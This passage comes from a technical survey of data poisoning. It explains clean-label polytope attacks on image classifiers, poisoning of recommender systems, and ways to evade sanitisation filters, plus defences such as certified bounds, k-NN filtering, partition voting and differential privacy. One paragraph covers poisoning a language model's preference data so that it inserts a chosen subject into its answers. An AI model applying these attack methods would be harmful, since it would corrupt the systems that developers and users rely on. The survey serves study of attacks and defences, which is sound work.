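Suppose two poisons have features (−3, 1) and (3, 1), the target is at (0, 0), both poisons score 1, and ‖w‖ is 0.5. Each poison is 3.16 from the target, so neither alone guarantees success. But their midpoint is 1 from the target, which guarantees the target a score of at least 0.5.

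The attack, called Convex Polytope, solves

```
minimise over the poisons p_j and weights c_ij:

    Σ_i  ‖ f_i(t) − Σ_j c_ij f_i(p_j) ‖²  /  ‖f_i(t)‖²

subject to:    no colour value of p_j changes by more than ε
```

where i runs over the surrogate networks. The weights may differ between networks, so the target can lie in a different part of each polytope. The division stops networks with large feature values from dominating the sum. The attacker also uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at every step, so that each surrogate stands for many slightly different networks.

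A CIFAR-10 experiment compared feature collision with Convex Polytope, using 18 surrogate networks of six designs. The victim retrained the last layer of a network on 500 images, including five poisoned ship images meant to make the network classify one frog as a ship. Two of the eight victim networks had designs not found among the surrogates. Feature collision never succeeded on more than half of the 50 target frogs against any victim network, while Convex Polytope succeeded on about half or more against most of them.

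If the victim retrained every layer, a polytope only in the last layer's features almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues then required a polytope at several depths of the network at once. The success rate rose above 60% for designs among the attacker's surrogates, but the attack still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, whose design differed most from the surrogates'.

### Putting the target in the middle

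Convex Polytope has no reason to move the target further inward once it is inside the polytope, so the target tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference between networks can push it out. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix all the weights at 1/k for k poisons:

```
minimise over the poisons p_j:    Σ_i  ‖ f_i(t) − (1/k) Σ_j f_i(p_j) ‖²  /  ‖f_i(t)‖²
```

The target's features now have to match the mean of the poisons' features, and the attacker no longer has to search for weights, which had taken most of the computing time.

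It is somewhat misleading to picture the target as safely inside a polytope, because the polytope formed by five poisons has at most four dimensions in a feature space of hundreds. Nearly any change of network moves the target off it, so the attack relies on the distance r staying small. The poisons stay apart because each starts from a different ship image and its pixels can change only slightly. The objective itself does not force them apart, since five perfect collisions would also have the right mean.

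Centring still helped. Aghakhani and colleagues compared equal weights with nine sets of fixed, unequal weights, and the more even sets generally succeeded more often. The table compares Convex Polytope with Bullseye Polytope and with a version that averages the features over three random dropout draws. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over eight victim networks and, in the first row, also over the course of the attack.

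| Victim retrains | Gain, three-draw Bullseye | Minutes, Convex Polytope | Minutes, Bullseye | Minutes, three-draw Bullseye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 7.4 | 1,002 | 47 | 88 |
| Every layer | 26.8 | 1,180 | 15 | 98 |

The frog-to-ship test was slightly easier than average. After 800 steps, the three-draw version succeeded 47% of the time on that pair and 41% across all 90 pairs of classes. Raising the number of poisons from three to ten increased ordinary Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 28% to 58%. Larger changes to the pixels helped much less. Success was 33% with ε at 0.03 (about 8 levels of 255, if colours run from 0 to 1) and 43% at both 0.1 and 0.3.

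These attackers knew which images the victim's network had first trained on, and trained their surrogates on the same ones. When the two sets of images did not overlap, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and centring the target made hardly any difference. The victim's network also had half as many training images in this test, so the lack of overlap may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the attacks seem to depend on knowing the training data as well as on having varied surrogates.

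Bullseye Polytope can also transfer to new photographs of the same object, which poison frogs did poorly. The attacker replaces the target's features with their average over several views. For 14 cars photographed from all sides, using five views instead of one raised success on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%, with the same five poisons.

Attacks are harder when the victim trains the model from scratch. In the shared benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope succeeded less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 26% for the gradient-matching attack Witches' Brew. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope did better, succeeding 44% of the time compared with 32% for Witches' Brew.

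### Recommenders that learn embeddings

Matrix factorisation learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item, as do many newer recommenders. An attacker can often collect the public ratings or clicks but rarely knows which model the company trains on them.

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, adapt their earlier random-walk attack to matrix factorisation. They keep its ranking loss but compute it only for the users who most influence the target item's predicted ratings. They find these users with influence functions, which estimate how much those predictions would change if a user's ratings were removed. They define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so the attacker only needs to pick the users with the highest values.

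With 0.5% fake users, the attack put a random item on 150 times as many top-N lists in a Yelp dataset. Like the random-walk attack's 580-fold increase, this ratio depends heavily on how many lists included the item before the attack. The attack also beat the baselines and still worked when the attacker did not know the system's parameters.

### The term that earlier attacks left out

Tang and colleagues point out that the attacker's gradient has two terms. The first is the direct effect of the fake data with the trained parameters held fixed, and the second is the effect through retraining. In matrix factorisation trained by gradient descent, a real user's predicted ratings depend only on the embeddings, so the direct term is zero and the whole gradient comes from retraining.

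They argue that four earlier studies ignored the second term completely: Li and colleagues' 2016 attack on matrix factorisation, the 2018 random-walk attack, Christakopoulou and Banerjee's 2019 attack, and the influence-function attack.

This criticism does not apply to the random-walk attack when the victim is the random-walk recommender it was designed for, because that recommender has no trained parameters. It makes more sense when the victim is a trained recommender, since the random walk is then a surrogate that leaves out training. That may be one reason why the optimised filler items did no better than random ones when Fang and colleagues tested their 2018 attack on matrix factorisation.

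The criticism is partly right about Li and colleagues' method, because their approximate gradient accounts for the retraining of item embeddings but not user embeddings.

Tang and colleagues compute the full gradient by differentiating through every training step, or save memory by differentiating through only the last few. On artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, differentiating through all 100 steps gave the target an HR@10 of 0.568, while differentiating through only the last 5% gave 0.368.

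The transfer test used Gowalla, a dataset of 13,100 users' visits to 14,000 venues, with 131 fake users added. The attacker used matrix factorisation as the surrogate and differentiated through the last 10% of its training. The table shows HR@50, the share of users whose top 50 recommendations included at least one of five target venues.

| Victim model | Popular venues, clean | Popular venues, attacked | Unpopular venues, clean | Unpopular venues, attacked |
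|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (same as surrogate) | 0.1014 | 0.1405 | 0.0005 | 0.0183 |
| Item autoencoder | 0.1043 | 0.1268 | 0.0005 | 0.0139 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.1177 | 0.1254 | 0.0018 | 0.0175 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.0957 | 0.1682 | 0.0025 | 0.0114 |
| Metric learning | 0.1159 | 0.1595 | 0.0019 | 0.0174 |
| Item similarity | 0.1498 | 0.2554 | 0.0069 | 0.0194 |

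For popular venues, the poison raised the hit ratio by 39% on the surrogate's own type of model, 76% on the variational autoencoder, 70% on the item-similarity system (which learns no embeddings), and only 7% on neural collaborative filtering. The surrogate's own type is therefore not always the most vulnerable. Some of these gains may come just from having fake users click the target, since random fake users sometimes succeeded too, though their results varied widely between victim models.

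The fuller gradient did not always improve transfer. It worked much better than the method of Li and colleagues against most victims when the surrogate was matrix factorisation. When the surrogate was an item autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs each item's list of users), the direct term alone usually transferred about as well as the fuller gradient or better. A more accurate gradient for the surrogate helps only if the victim responds to the poison in a similar way.

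### Optimising against the worst nearby model

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a test of the attack by Tang and colleagues on MovieLens-1M. The attacker used matrix factorisation as the surrogate and promoted five random films. HR@10 rose by 32% when the victim used the same model. The rise was smaller on other models. It was 16% on BPR, which learns to rank a user's chosen items above others, 22% on LightGCN, which averages embeddings across the graph of users and items, and 18% on SGL, which adds a second training task to LightGCN.

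To reduce this gap, Xie and colleagues stop optimising for the surrogate exactly as trained. They first shift its trained parameters θ* by a small amount Δ in the direction that most increases the attacker's loss A, and then choose fake data X that work even there:

```
minimise over X:    max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of  A(θ* + Δ)

where θ* minimises over θ:    L_train(X_real ∪ X, θ)
```

This adds a third level between the attacker's choice and the training. The attacker approximates it with one gradient:

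```
Δ  =  ε × ∇A(θ*) / ‖∇A(θ*)‖

A(θ* + Δ)  ≈  A(θ*)  +  ε ‖∇A(θ*)‖
```

The method therefore penalises fake data whose effect depends sharply on the exact parameters. Suppose one set of fake data gives an attack loss of 1.0 with a slope of 8, and another gives 1.1 with a slope of 2. An ordinary attacker would choose the first because its loss is lower. With ε = 0.05, the worst-case losses are about 1.4 and 1.2, so the new method selects the second.

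Xie and colleagues prove that this limits the attack loss on any victim whose parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. Such closeness is a strong assumption, because rotating all the embeddings of a matrix factorisation together leaves every prediction unchanged, so two models with identical recommendations can have very different parameters. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. The table shows HR@20 on MovieLens-1M with 1% fake users. SimGCL is another graph-based model.

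| Victim | Clean | Attack by Tang and colleagues | With worst-case step | Gain from the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0614 | 0.0743 | 0.0783 | 5% |
| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0333 | 0.0434 | 30% |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 | 0.0642 | 31% |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 | 0.0229 | 17% |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 | 0.0234 | 15% |

The paper reports gains of 48% on BPR and 27% on matrix factorisation relative to clean data, of which the extra step itself accounts for 30% and 5%. The step helped most on models other than the surrogate, as intended, and it also improved four other base attacks on all five victims. It requires one more gradient calculation per round, which increased the running time by about 5% or less. The radius has to be moderate, since a large shift moves the surrogate away from anything training would produce.

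The improvements were smaller on the largest dataset, Amazon-book, which has 52,643 users and 91,599 items. On BPR, the combined attack raised the hit ratio from 0.116% to 0.140%, or about 13 more users, using about 526 fake accounts. Mao and colleagues' IndirectAD reached a higher hit ratio on an Amazon books dataset with a twentieth of that share of fake accounts. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but using an intermediate item that is easier to promote may matter at least as much as correcting for the surrogate.

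## Defences and what they achieve

In the attacks described so far, the developer trains on whatever data arrives. A developer can also restrict where a poison sample may lie, make the model respond less to any one sample, find and delete the poison, or train in a way that stops a few samples from changing the output. How well these defences work depends heavily on whether the attacker planned for them.

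### Limiting where poison may lie

In the example of poisoning an average, the damage depended on how far out the attacker could place the point. An outlier filter limits that distance. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) combines two such filters for a two-class classifier. The sphere filter removes any sample too far from the mean of its labelled class. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line joining the two class means, because that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.

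They then worked out a limit on the damage that any attack can do. Let F be the set of samples that pass the filters, and let ε be the number of poison samples divided by the number of clean ones. The argument has four steps:

1. With a large training set and suitable regularisation, the loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Adding the poison's own loss to that average can only raise it, because a loss is never negative.
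3. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so any other model θ has a total at least as high.
4. For a given θ, the worst possible poison puts every sample at the one point in F where θ has its highest loss.

Together these steps give

```
test loss after any attack   ≤  (approximately)

    average loss of θ on the clean data  +  ε × (highest loss of θ on any point in F)
```

This holds for every θ, so the developer can search for the θ that gives the lowest bound. The bound also relies on the filters removing few important clean samples. The third step fails for neural networks, because training may stop at a poor local minimum.

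The bound can be loose. With nine clean points of mean 0 and one poison point between −5 and 5, setting θ to 0 gives a bound that is 25/9, or about 2.78, above the clean loss. The worst attack adds 0.25. Most of the difference is the poison's own loss, which is large because a mean cannot fit an outlier. The bound is much tighter when the model fits the poison well, as it did in tests on images.

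Steinhardt and colleagues trained SVMs on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and on the 1,800 dog and fish images that Koh and Liang attacked. They filtered the training data using the true class centres. Even with 30% poison, no attack raised the error above 4%, and the certified upper bounds were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. Gradient ascent on the test loss, the method of the 2012 SVM attack, did less damage than the attack they derived from their bound, apparently because gradient ascent stopped at local maxima.

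A real developer has to estimate the true centres from data that may contain poison. The digits and the dog and fish images remained safe with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the attacker could move an estimated centre sideways, which tilted the slab and made room for poison on the wrong side of the other class. The error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish.

Text classifiers were vulnerable even when the filters used the true centres. On IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which give the attacker many ways to make poison that passes the filters.

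Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters, including one that removes samples far from their nearest neighbours and one that removes samples a first model fits badly. Existing attacks, which were not designed to evade the filters, failed. Attacks designed to evade them succeeded with 3% poison, raising the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on Enron's emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The filters check each sample separately, but an attacker can coordinate the samples so that each one looks ordinary. A filter that stops an older attack may offer little protection against an attacker who expects that filter.

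The filter based on training loss was the hardest to evade without exact knowledge of the system. It greatly reduced the damage when the attacker assumed the wrong loss function or training algorithm. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on regression models that balances damage against the risk of detection. The attack got past existing defences, some of which made the model perform worse than it did with no defence.

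### Weakening the model's response

Demontis and colleagues found weakly regularised classifiers easier to poison, but that doesn't tell a developer how strong the penalty should be.

The averaging example can show why the answer depends on the poison. Suppose the nine clean points now have mean 2, as do the developer's trusted validation data, and the attacker may place one point between 0 and 10. The developer adds a penalty λθ² to the sum of squared distances, so training gives

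```
θ*  =  (18 + p) / (10 + λ)
```

With no poison, it gives 18/(9 + λ). The table shows how far each choice of λ leaves the validation loss above its minimum.

| Choice of λ | No poison | Poison at 10 | Poison at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0, the best value for clean data | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Fixed at 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Chosen again on trusted data | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The fixed penalty of 4 exactly cancels one attack, but it does harm when there is no attack or when the attacker puts the poison point at the other end. A developer who chooses λ again after the poison arrives limits the attacker to 0.04, wherever the point is.

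Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the damage by keeping λ fixed. They name the feature-selection attack of Xiao and colleagues as an example. They put the developer's choice of λ into the outer problem alongside the attacker's choice of poison D_p:

```
minimise over λ, maximise over D_p:    L(D_val, θ*)

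where θ* minimises over θ:    L_train(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)  with penalty strength λ
```

The search optimises the poison by hypergradient ascent and λ by hypergradient descent. Each experiment used 512 clean training samples, 171 trusted validation samples and up to 85 poison samples. With logistic regression, poison greatly raised the error when λ was tiny or tuned only on clean data. A very large λ kept the error steady, but the model was poor even without an attack. When the developer retuned λ, the model was as accurate on clean data as the model tuned only on clean data, and its error rose only moderately under attack.

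A network with 266,433 parameters, trained to tell dogs from fish, behaved similarly. With weak regularisation, its error reached 12% at the largest budget. With a separate λ for each layer, chosen again under attack, the error levelled off once poison reached about 10%. These penalties grew with the amount of poison, fastest in the later layers.

These results depend on a trusted validation set a third as large as the training set, which many developers lack. The search also finds only approximate solutions, so a better attack might do more damage.

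Koh, Steinhardt and Liang seem to contradict this result. They made poison for one penalty strength, then varied the strength that the developer used. When the developer also removed samples far from their class centre, the error generally rose with stronger regularisation. They explain that a heavily penalised model struggles to fit the poison and the clean data together, so its fit to the clean data suffers. The table shows the same effect when the poison is at 0, where a λ of 4 does worse than no penalty. But the developer in their study did not choose the strength on trusted data. The two studies are compatible if the advice is to choose λ again on trusted data, not simply to increase it.

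### Recognising fake users

Fang and colleagues also tested a defence against their attack on graph-based recommenders. Their detector computes five features for each user. Four measure how far the user's ratings are from each item's average, and three of those give more weight to items with few ratings. The fifth is the gap between the user's highest ratings and the rest. The detector then compares each user with the most similar users among 150 known fake users and 150 normal users.

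The detector wrongly flagged about 5% of normal users on MovieLens and 7% on Amazon Instant Video. It missed between 16% and 50% of the optimised attack's fake users, and generally missed a larger share as their number grew. With 1% fake users, the optimised fakes were harder to detect than random ones on MovieLens, where the detector missed 39% of the optimised fakes and 24% of the random ones. They were slightly easier to detect on Amazon Instant Video, where it missed 22% of the optimised fakes and 28% of the random ones.

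Even a low false-alarm rate matters when fake users are rare. With 1% fake users on the Video dataset, the detector caught about 40 of the 51 fakes but also flagged about 370 real users, so about nine in ten flagged accounts were genuine. Fang and colleagues removed every flagged account, which would leave the real users among them without personalised recommendations.

After the removal, the attack's HR@10 on Video fell from 0.0625 to 0.0197 with 1% fake users, and from 0.2966 to 0.1788 with 5%. At 1%, the optimised attack still achieved more than twice the 0.0087 reached by random fake users. The before-and-after figures are not strictly comparable, because the hit ratio without any attack was also different, at 0.0019 before the removal and 0.0008 after.

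For each attack, Fang and colleagues trained the detector on fake users that the same attack had produced. A real provider would seldom have such examples and would probably catch fewer fakes. The attacker in these tests also made no attempt to avoid the detector.

### Checking an image against its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that removes a training image if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. A poison frog is labelled "frog" but has an airplane's features, so its neighbours are mostly airplanes and the filter removes it.

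The poisons also lie close to each other and all carry the same label, so if k is too small, a poison's neighbours may be mostly other poisons. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend a k more than twice the number of poisons. The developer doesn't know that number, but can set k to between one and two times the number of images in a class. A much larger k starts to remove good images, because each neighbourhood then includes too many images from other classes.

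The filter was tested on 16 sets of 50 poisons for CIFAR-10. Each set had succeeded without a defence. With k at 5,000, the size of a class, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and stopped every attack. It also removed about 300 clean images (0.6%) in each test. Removing the 1% of images farthest from their class centre caught only 395 poisons and stopped half the attacks.

The neighbour filter removed all 510 Convex Polytope poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. The distance filter removed 509 of the poisons but also 9.1% of the clean images. Training the network's features to withstand small changes in the pixels stopped 98.6% of the attacks but cut test accuracy from about 94% to 85%.

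If the target's class has few images, it may not supply enough neighbours to outvote the poisoned images. Peri and colleagues solved this problem in their tests by duplicating images from the smaller classes until all classes were the same size.

The filter works only if the network's features still place the poison among images with different labels. In these experiments, the network used to measure distances had been trained only on clean data. Shafahi and colleagues had found that retraining every layer can move a poisoned frog image back among the other frogs, so that its label agrees with its neighbours' labels. A developer who trained on the poison before filtering would therefore probably miss some of it. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may work less well against attacks that do not cluster the poison among images with other labels. Gradient matching, for example, doesn't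 require the poison to have the target's features.

### Finding Beta Poisoning's clusters

Beta Poisoning also puts its samples among the wrong class, and packs them tightly around the mean. Gulciftci and Gursoy designed four defences in 2025 to exploit this:

- The proximity defence flags a sample if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small.
- The mean-distance defence flags a sample if it lies too close to the mean of the opposite class.
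- The clustering defence groups one class's samples by their distance to the other class's mean and flags the nearest group.
- The neighbourhood defence flags a sample if the majority label changes when the number of neighbours doubles.

The first of these reverses the usual outlier filter, which removes isolated samples instead of crowded ones.

The table shows how well they did on two-class tasks from three datasets. Precision is the share of flagged samples that were really poison.

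| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Precision, MNIST | Precision, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.994 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean distance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.994 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clustering | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 0.952 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.747 | 0.545 | 0.619 |

The perfect scores come from favourable test conditions. The researchers set each defence's parameters to the values that gave the highest accuracy, which required knowing which samples were poison. A proximity threshold that was too low missed poison, and one that was too high flagged clean samples. Using the mean-distance and clustering defences also requires knowing which class the attacker is targeting.

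The main experiments used 20% poison, which particularly suits the proximity defence. By default, this defence compares each sample with a number of neighbours equal to 10% of the dataset, so a poison sample's neighbours can all be poison too. If poison were only 5% of the data, at least half of those neighbours would be clean and the average distance would rise. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave to future work any attacks that try to evade the four defences. Spreading the poison out would be an obvious first attempt, though it might weaken the attack.

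### Training separate models and taking a vote

A developer can also limit a sample's influence without knowing whether it is poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote on every new input. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning a sample into a number, assigns each sample to a part. For images, it can simply add up the pixel values. Because the hash depends only on the sample itself, an attacker cannot move other people's samples between parts.

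The guarantee follows in a few lines. Adding or removing one sample changes one part of the data, so it changes at most one classifier and one vote. If a vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by 2. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction therefore cannot change as long as

```
number of samples added or removed  ≤  (n₁ − n₂) / 2,  rounded down
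```

provided that a tie goes to the original winner. If ties go the other way, the developer first subtracts 1 from the gap.

Suppose 60 of 100 classifiers vote "frog", 30 vote "airplane" and 10 vote for other classes. After 14 poison samples, the count is at worst 46 to 44, so "frog" still wins. A fifteenth could produce a tie. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another.

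The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the poison, so it covers label flips, feature collisions and hypergradients. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors whose trigger has no effect without poisoned training data.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. The equivalent number was 20 on German traffic signs and only nine on CIFAR-10, or 0.018% of its 50,000 training images. Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes but leaves each classifier less data to learn from. A digit classifier can learn from a few dozen images, but a classifier of photographs needs many more, so the developer cannot split its training data into as many parts.

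Training classifiers on separate parts of the data and having them vote may be close to the best that any defence can do. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if a task needs n clean samples to learn, a training set of N samples can tolerate at most a number of poison samples roughly proportional to N/n. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible. Later versions of the method let the parts overlap. *Run-Off Election* (2023) describes one in which a hash function sorts the samples into small buckets and a second hash function sends each bucket to several classifiers.

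### Stronger guarantees against label flips

If the attacker can change only labels, each classifier can safely learn features from all the images, as long as it uses only the labels from its own part of the training data. This raised the number of label flips that Levine and Feizi could guarantee against, for half of the test images, to more than 600 on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

Their guarantee still assumes that a single flip is enough to change any classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand, then finds the smallest set of flips that would change the overall vote.

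The calculation uses the fact that an extremely wide neural network behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel. If the constant C is small enough, every training point's dual variable equals C, whatever the labels are. The score of a new input is then proportional to

```
Σ_i  y_i K(x_i, x)
```

Changing a label no longer changes the dual variables, so the two-level problem reduces to one level. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the score. If four training points contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10. Flipping the first label reduces it to 2, and flipping the second as well reduces it to −4, which changes the prediction. The classifier is therefore certain to withstand any one flip.

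For networks trained with a squared loss, a similar calculation gave the following results. The figures are medians over correctly classified test images.

| Dataset | Few parts | Label flips withstood | Many parts | Label flips withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

With strongly regularised classifiers, a few large parts gave better guarantees than many small ones and needed about a hundredth as many classifiers. More parts helped when regularisation was weak. The best k therefore depends on how much poison each classifier can withstand by itself.

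These medians are lower than the 2020 figures of more than 300 flips on CIFAR-10 and 600 on MNIST, although Levine and Feizi counted all test images, not just the correctly classified ones. The base classifiers also differed, so the table is better evidence about the number of parts than about progress since 2020. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a single SVM-like model that kept some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas no image in Levine and Feizi's tests had a guarantee beyond 500. The new calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and none of these figures apply to an attacker who adds images.

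Voting can also help where no guarantee applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests an attack that inserts a chosen subject into the answers of a language model with about a billion parameters. The attacker altered 10% of the examples of preferred answers used in training. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against 20 models that voted on each token. All 20 models probably had some poison in their training data, so the simple guarantee would be worthless. Voting may have helped because each model was trained on only about a twentieth of the poison samples. Souly and colleagues had found that the number of poison samples mattered more than their share, although they studied a different kind of attack.

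### Adding noise to training

Differential privacy limits how much any one sample can change the probability of each possible trained model. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one sample multiplies or divides that probability by at most e^ε. Here ε is a privacy setting, not the share of poison. For neural networks, developers usually approximate this by limiting the length of each sample's gradient and adding random noise to every training step.

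With m poison samples, the factors multiply. Since the loss is never negative, its average over the random noise satisfies

```
average validation loss with poison  ≤  e^(mε) × average validation loss without poison
```

Differential privacy limits how much poisoning can raise the validation loss, which the attacker is trying to maximise, and the same inequality holds for the error rate. Suppose a model trained with ε = 0.1 has an average error of 2%. Ten poison samples can multiply that error by at most e¹, or about 2.7, which raises it to 5.4%. With 50 samples, the factor is 148 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee. With ε = 1, the factor is about 22,000 for ten samples. A smaller ε gives a better guarantee but requires more noise, which makes the clean model less accurate. The common approximate version also allows a small probability of exceeding the limit, which weakens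 the bound further.

### Defences against metagradients

Most of these defences are older than the metagradient attack by Engstrom and colleagues. Gulciftci and Gursoy tested defences only against Beta Poisoning, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues considered only label flips, so neither study measured how a defence would affect the metagradient attack.

The closest test is the 2020 regularisation study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. They computed hypergradients by working backwards through the training steps and started from new random weights at every update, as Engstrom and colleagues later did. Their results suggest that choosing the regularisation strength on trusted data would help against metagradients too. But their network took 2,048 ready-made features as input and trained on 512 clean samples, which makes it much easier to defend than an image network trained on 40,000 pictures.

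The voting guarantee applies to metagradient attacks, but it covers far fewer changes than Engstrom and colleagues made. They replaced 1,000 images, which counts as 2,000 changes. Levine and Feizi could protect half of CIFAR-10's test images against only nine changes.
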